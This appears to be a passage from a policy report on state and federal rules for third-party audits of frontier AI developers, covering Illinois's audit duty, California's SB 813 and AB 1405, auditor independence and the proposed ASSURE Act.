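The formula for how long a finding stays current is 1 − d/T, where d is the delay and T is the time between models. Here d is at least 8 months and T is 4 months, so the audit is never current for any of these models. A faster auditor would not solve the problem, because even a report published on 1 January 2029 would appear on the day the last audited model was replaced.

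Faults in how a company works can last much longer. If a developer stopped doing a promised security check in January 2028 and would otherwise have gone without it for three years, the same audit would expose the fault after 16 months, with 20 months (56% of the three years) remaining. An auditor could also find that staff routinely skip tests before a release, that nobody has the authority to delay a release, or that the company changed its framework without telling the public. These faults leave records, and they could affect every future model until someone corrects them.

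The Act relies on developers for faster warnings. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and must normally send the state a summary of internal risks every three months. The auditor can later check those summaries for accuracy, which gives staff a reason to write them honestly. Preparing for an audit can also expose problems, as Anthropic found when it assembled records for METR.

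### The shortage of auditors

Opponents argued that nobody was ready to perform the audits Illinois was requiring. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Three other industry groups called the requirement premature for similar reasons, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

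The Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models, and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase is borrowed from financial auditing, where such standards exist. James and Chase Malackowski write in *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026, first published by the Chicago Tribune) that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors, though California is planning a register.

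Wisor expects developers to consider the four largest accounting firms, and possibly research organisations such as METR and Transluce, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The accounting firms know how to compare a company's conduct with its written rules. But when they audited platforms in the EU, they handled the hardest questions mostly by checking procedures and paperwork. The research organisations understand the models better but have less experience with compliance audits.

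The Malackowskis add that many research organisations work with the companies they would audit, which they believe the Act forbids. That reading seems too strict, because the Act bans financial interests, not research relationships, and expressly allows auditors to charge a fee. However, the ban would not stop an auditor from being lenient with a company to keep access to its models. The Act also allows an accounting firm to hire technical specialists for each audit.

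Supporters answer that the law will create the auditors it requires. The NYU center argues that the 2028 start gives companies and auditors time to prepare, and that guaranteed demand will encourage them to develop methods. It suggests the state's emergency management agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

The Malackowskis also expect a profession to form and compare AI with electricity in the 1890s. Buildings were catching fire, manufacturers insisted their products were safe, and an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test them. That laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from the demand they predict. Their example also differs from Illinois's law because insurers lose money when a dangerous product passes a test and therefore want accurate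 results, whereas an AI developer that pays for its own audit may prefer a lenient one.

New York City's hiring law is a closer precedent. It quickly created a market for bias audits, but not every audit tested the hiring tool properly. Illinois will probably have enough auditors by 2028, but it has done little to make sure they are good.

### Why California and New York have no audit duty

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* also says that New York requires none, although WTTW reported that the state requires a single audit when a developer first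 qualifies.

New York only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* objects that a company can satisfy this rule whether it uses rigorous evaluators or consultants who just tick boxes.

The New York bill originally went further and would have made large developers hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, Alex Bores, still supported outside audits shortly before the legislature voted. In his talk *Frontier Model Safety*, from around the start of June 2025, he listed an audit by a firm of the company's choice among the bill's four main duties.

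Accounts differ on how the audit was removed. The NYU center says legislators passed it and then quietly removed it after months of negotiations that industry strongly influenced. MultiState says an earlier amendment had already removed it before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated her own changes that December. If MultiState is right, much of the best-documented lobbying came too late to explain the removal. One industry group spent over $100,000 on ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, according to Transformer, but its campaign began only in June and continued while Hochul was deciding whether to sign.

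Industry pressure had started before then. Bores said in his talk that trade associations opposed the bill and that many big companies were fighting it privately. In June, *State AI patchwork takes shape*, from the start-up lobby group Engine, objected to the bill's audit and transparency requirements. This pressure is a plausible reason for the removal, but neither MultiState nor the NYU center quotes a legislator saying so. MultiState reports that Bores's office accepted the loss of another duty, to protect whistleblowers, because it believed existing labour law already covered most cases.

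Hochul's changes also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have applied even if a developer's own framework allowed the release. The changes cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, the amounts Illinois later adopted.

A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets developers follow a federal law instead if the state finds that law's audit and reporting rules at least substantially equivalent. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would greatly expand on Illinois's audit requirement, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported the same month that leading members of both parties had strongly criticised a bipartisan House draft on AI.

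## California's register of AI auditors and verification organisations

California has started by setting rules for AI auditors, whereas Illinois will require audits before anyone has settled who is qualified to do them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate expert AI auditors, and AB 1405, which makes AI auditors register. Neither law requires any company to have an audit. Newsom cited recent AI incidents as a reason to act and also called for national rules, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

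### Designating expert auditors

SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO), which the state recognises as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for becoming an IVO, set application requirements and decide how to suspend or remove one that performs badly. Under the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its methods of measuring risk and how it manages conflicts of interest. The deadline applies only to the criteria and procedures, so the state may recognise the first IVOs later.

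An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. This bars a company from paying directly for a pass, but a company that fails can still hire a different IVO next time, as Gujarat's plants could with their auditors before the reform.

Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The reports cover its methods and any changes in its funding or governance, but they don't have to include the results of its assessments.

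### Regulatory markets

The theory behind IVOs comes from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires companies to hire one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government checks whether they are achieving the outcomes and can withdraw their licences if they aren't.

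Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported both Californian bills, described them in similar terms. It said the state would set goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and accredited experts would verify whether AI systems met them. Its letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for legislators that July.

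The main promised advantage of private verifiers is speed, because they can replace a test as soon as a new model makes it useless, whereas a legislature may need years to change a technical rule. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. Several verifiers can also work at once, so developers would not have to queue for a single government institute. But competition does not shorten the negotiations over access that delay many audits. California's version has not yet produced any assessments.

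The danger is that companies will shop for the easiest verifier. This can happen even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each one has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a particular unsafe model, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer that hires k verifiers in turn and publishes only a favourable report has a

1 − 0.9^k

chance of obtaining a false pass. With one verifier the chance is 10%, and with five it is 41%. Verifiers who notice that lenient competitors attract more clients may then loosen their own tests, which raises the chance further.

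California has no equivalent of the EU rule against applying to several notified bodies at once, and a company does not have to disclose an earlier audit that went badly. The agency could make it easier to see when companies shop around for a favourable assessment by requiring IVOs to record each assessment when it begins, as medical researchers register trials before they know the results.

California also left out two parts of the theory. It does not require companies to buy anyone's services, and it does not set the outcomes. Each organisation applying to become an IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods, which the agency considers alongside existing standards when deciding whom to designate. Two IVOs could therefore use different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the law provides no way for readers to tell which is right.

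### What a passed audit is worth in court

SB 813 originally offered developers a much larger reward for passing. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how the bill changed, and the committee's analysis describes the version that legislators considered in July 2026.

| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | What those bodies would do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The attorney general, for renewable three-year terms | Certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certificates | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care |
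| July 2026 | The Business and Consumer Services Agency, using criteria from a new state commission | Apply the commission's advanced safety standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted | The Government Operations Agency | Assess risks with methods they propose themselves | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Suppose a model gives someone dangerous instructions for repairing a gas boiler, and the injured person sues the developer for negligence. Under the early version, a certificate valid at the time of the injury would have led the court to presume that the developer had been careful. The injured person could have overcome this presumption only with evidence about the developer's conduct, much of which the developer would hold. Under the enacted law, a judge or jury can weigh the audit along with the other evidence. The clause refers only to the fact that an audit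 took place, so courts will have to decide how much a critical report counts for or against the developer.

The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. It would also have made a false pass more valuable to them, which would have raised what a lenient certifier could earn (V in the inequality used for Gujarat's auditors). Injured people would have borne part of the loss from each false pass. Legislators had good grounds for removing the presumption, but they did not replace it with a duty to be audited. A company now has little reason to hire an IVO unless its customers or insurers ask for an assessment, or it wants one to support its public claims.

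### The register

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering. The bill's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

To join the register, auditors pay a fee and submit their contact details, any certifications they hold, a description of up to 500 words and an account of their procedures, from which they may remove trade secrets. The law requires them to use competent staff and to follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist, but the register is not a licensing system, and the agency does not have to test their competence before registering them. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement,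 though companies may still advertise a registered auditor as state-approved.

AB 1405's rules on audit reports are better. An auditor must describe any important gaps in its evidence or access, which Illinois does not expressly require. It must also keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years, so someone could later check its work. But the report goes to the audited company, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it, so a resident could look up an auditor's name and procedures and still might not learn whether any company had passed or failed.

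Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and audit firms are not allowed to punish employees who report it. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or correct the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their profession's own standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, but the board will have to judge AI audits and may not have AI experts.

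### Whether unpaid researchers must register

The ban on unregistered audits has no exemption for academics, journalists or unpaid work. A researcher who charges nothing still "conducts" an audit. The ban's reach therefore depends on the definition of a covered audit.

Most of the uninvited audits of the past decade would not have required registration. For example, Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well face-analysis products worked without examining the companies' internal controls, and the researchers who counted Grok's images also studied what a product did.

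Researchers who study a company from the inside are more likely to need to register. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks. An outside team that checked whether a developer's controls matched its framework would probably be conducting a covered audit, even if, like Transluce at OpenAI, it took no payment.

The wording of AB 1405 is also a problem, because it defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party but bans any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit. A professor who examined a company's controls on her own initiative might fall under the ban without fitting the definition of an auditor who can register. Read literally, the ban could even cover a company's internal auditors. Legislators probably did not want either result, and the agency can clarify the rule by regulation.

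An earlier version avoided most of these problems. It covered only audits required by state statute, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. The final definition also covers voluntary compliance audits. This makes sense for a state that requires so few audits, but it puts more researchers at risk.

The risk is probably small, because AB 1405 states no penalty for someone who never registers, and the agency's powers to investigate and punish apply to registered auditors. But researchers already face account bans and possible lawsuits, and an unclear law gives cautious university lawyers another reason to discourage this work. A sentence exempting independent, unpaid research would have removed the doubt.

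### The shortened job ban

AB 1405 originally barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of finishing its audit. Legislators then added a rule barring auditors from examining a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

The enacted law narrows the second rule to people who had an important role in whatever the audit covers. The first rule now applies only while the person is working on the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company a few days later.

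The final wording is stricter in one way, because it bars auditors from seeking or discussing a job during the audit, while earlier versions barred them only from accepting one. This stops the most obvious exchange of favours, but an auditor can still hope that leniency will lead to an offer, and AI companies can pay far more than most audit organisations. A future salary is therefore part of V even if nobody mentions it.

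One argument for a short ban is that few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and some would refuse the work if it closed off job opportunities for a year. Brundage and colleagues know how scarce these specialists are, but still recommended a waiting period in both directions. A six-month ban, or one limited to the people who lead an audit, would have been a reasonable compromise.

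### Support and opposition

The bills' supporters argued that California needed qualified auditors whatever it later decided to require. The Alliance for Secure AI pointed out that no reliable standards existed for who could test advanced AI. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reports that Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said the state had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

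Opponents mostly objected to California acting alone. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned against California creating a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet told the committee that Ohio was considering its own plan for IVOs and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme, so companies might face incompatible definitions of good practice. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing the agency to follow existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable. The objection is also weaker because SB 813 does not require anyone to undergo an audit.

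The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the seven-person commission in the July version could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law replaced the commission with an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups bring in more expertise but also let AI companies help shape the standards for choosing their own assessors.

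Industry groups had earlier opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked common standards. The committee thought this might explain why legislators had repeatedly failed to require audits. A version of SB 53, for example, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but that requirement was dropped. By July 2026, California had not enacted any of the independent AI audit requirements its legislators had proposed.

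The shortage of auditors deters legislators from requiring audits, but it will probably last as long as nobody has to hire an auditor. Illinois is trying to solve this by creating demand for audits, while California is trying to organise the supply of auditors. California's approach is less likely to produce a rush of bad audits, but its register may have very few entries.

### Four definitions of an independent auditor

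California's two laws do not define independence in quite the same way, and other definitions differ more.

| Source | What it requires of an auditor |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | No payment that depends on the result, and no operational or management dependence on the client |
| AB 1405 | No relationship likely to impair independence, no auditing of its own work, and no job talks during the audit |
| AI Evaluator Forum | No ownership or control by frontier AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on the findings |
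| ISO/IEC 42006 | Impartiality in organisations that certify how companies manage AI |

ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard. All four definitions would let the audited company pay the auditor. AB 1405 is broader than Illinois's ban on financial interests because it includes business and employment relationships. A consultancy that sold a developer's models to its own clients, as Accenture does with Claude, would have trouble meeting AB 1405's requirement.

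The researcher Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that a separate set of independence guidelines, from the AI Evaluator Forum, overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, an evaluator receives a job offer from the company he is still assessing, at four times his salary. AB 1405 would forbid him to negotiate, but it would not remove another pressure in the example, his fear that a critical report would end his access to the company.

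*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. The first, the auditor's party, concerns who controls the auditor, which ISO/IEC 42006 and professional codes already cover. The second, "substrate", concerns the AI model and other technical components that the auditor and the audited system might share. The third is evidence, which scores higher the harder it would be for the company to have altered or invented it.

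Substrate matters because auditors increasingly use AI to search through records. If the audited system and the auditor's AI each miss a share p of faults, and ρ measures how closely their mistakes coincide, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0), both miss 4%. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 12%. If their mistakes always coincide (ρ = 1), both miss 20%, so the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors that use the same model helps little. When every pair has a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth fewer than two independent ones.

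An IVO could meet all of California's criteria and still score badly on these scales. As a separate organisation paid by the client, it would score 2 for party. It would score 3 for substrate if its staff did the checking, but only 1 for evidence if they relied on logs that the client could alter. The audit's grade is its lowest score, so it would get a 1. If the IVO instead used the client's model to do the checking, the grade would fall to 0.

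The grades show where an audit is weak, which the label "independent" cannot do. They would be harder to use in law, because a company and a regulator could dispute every score, but they can usually tell whether an auditor is negotiating for a job. The proposal also acknowledges that a high grade does not mean the auditor asked the right questions. A regulator could sensibly keep California's prohibitions as a minimum and also ask auditors to publish the three scores.

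### Conditions for useful assessment

Assessment needs more than independence. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example, saying its scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

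Assessors also need tests that measure what they are supposed to. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), such tests are notoriously hard to build, assessors struggle to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

California's laws meet these conditions unevenly. Removing the legal presumption made it less likely that audits would mainly protect companies. But AB 1405 covers only the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a company could pass an audit even if its product causes harm that no state law addresses. IVOs can examine a wider range of risks. Whether they examine the most important harms will depend on the criteria the agency writes by 2028 and on what their clients pay them to examine.

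### Licensing and public funding

Virginia may go further than a register and license IVOs. Its legislature has asked a state commission on technology to recommend a licensing law and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified on the Californian bills. Licensing would be more useful than registration if the state tested auditors' competence before letting them work, but it would also make it harder for small research groups to enter the field.

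The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit evaluators and help fund them. It objects that safety claims about AI still rely on tests run by the companies or by vendors the companies choose. A clearinghouse could provide central funding, which was one part of the Gujarat reform, without requiring the government to carry out the audits.

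### Federal proposals

Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would combine licensing with mandatory audits. According to the California committee, large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law. It would also judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, which Illinois does not require auditors to do. Developers would have to give IVOs prompt access to staff and unredacted records.

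A federal center would license the independent verification organisations (IVOs), receive their results and refer possible violations to the attorney general. Developers would still choose and hire their own IVO, but a lenient one would be more likely to be caught and could lose its licence. The center would publish periodic summaries of the overall findings, which might not identify the companies that had failed.

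Anthropic published its own proposal the same month. In 2024 the company had argued that it was too early to know what standards a compulsory testing system should use. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests.

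Anthropic's draft framework would require developers to work regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted version of the developer's risk report, question the company and use its most capable models. It would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the report and whether the redactions were appropriate. METR already does something close to this at Anthropic, so the company would have less to change than some of its competitors. Anthropic also suggests government grants or pooled funding for evaluators, which would make them less dependent on any one developer.

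### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would give California's government much more control over who audits AI companies. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

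If the state assigned auditors, companies would lose their main source of influence over them, as they did under random assignment in Gujarat. State assignment would also answer the objection that Anthropic and OpenAI can end their current evaluations whenever they like. The prospect of a future job at the company could still influence an auditor, and the state would need to find enough specialists to assign.

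The bill would also require developers to assess the risk of catastrophe before using a new model internally, as well as before releasing it. They would have to report critical incidents faster, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report the year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about them. The bill would let California's emergency services office issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

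The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring the bill, and some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. Mowshowitz strongly supports it, provided legislators fix some technical problems. This backing may help the bill survive, but legislators had only just received it, and SB 813 lost its commission and safety standards in the weeks before it passed.
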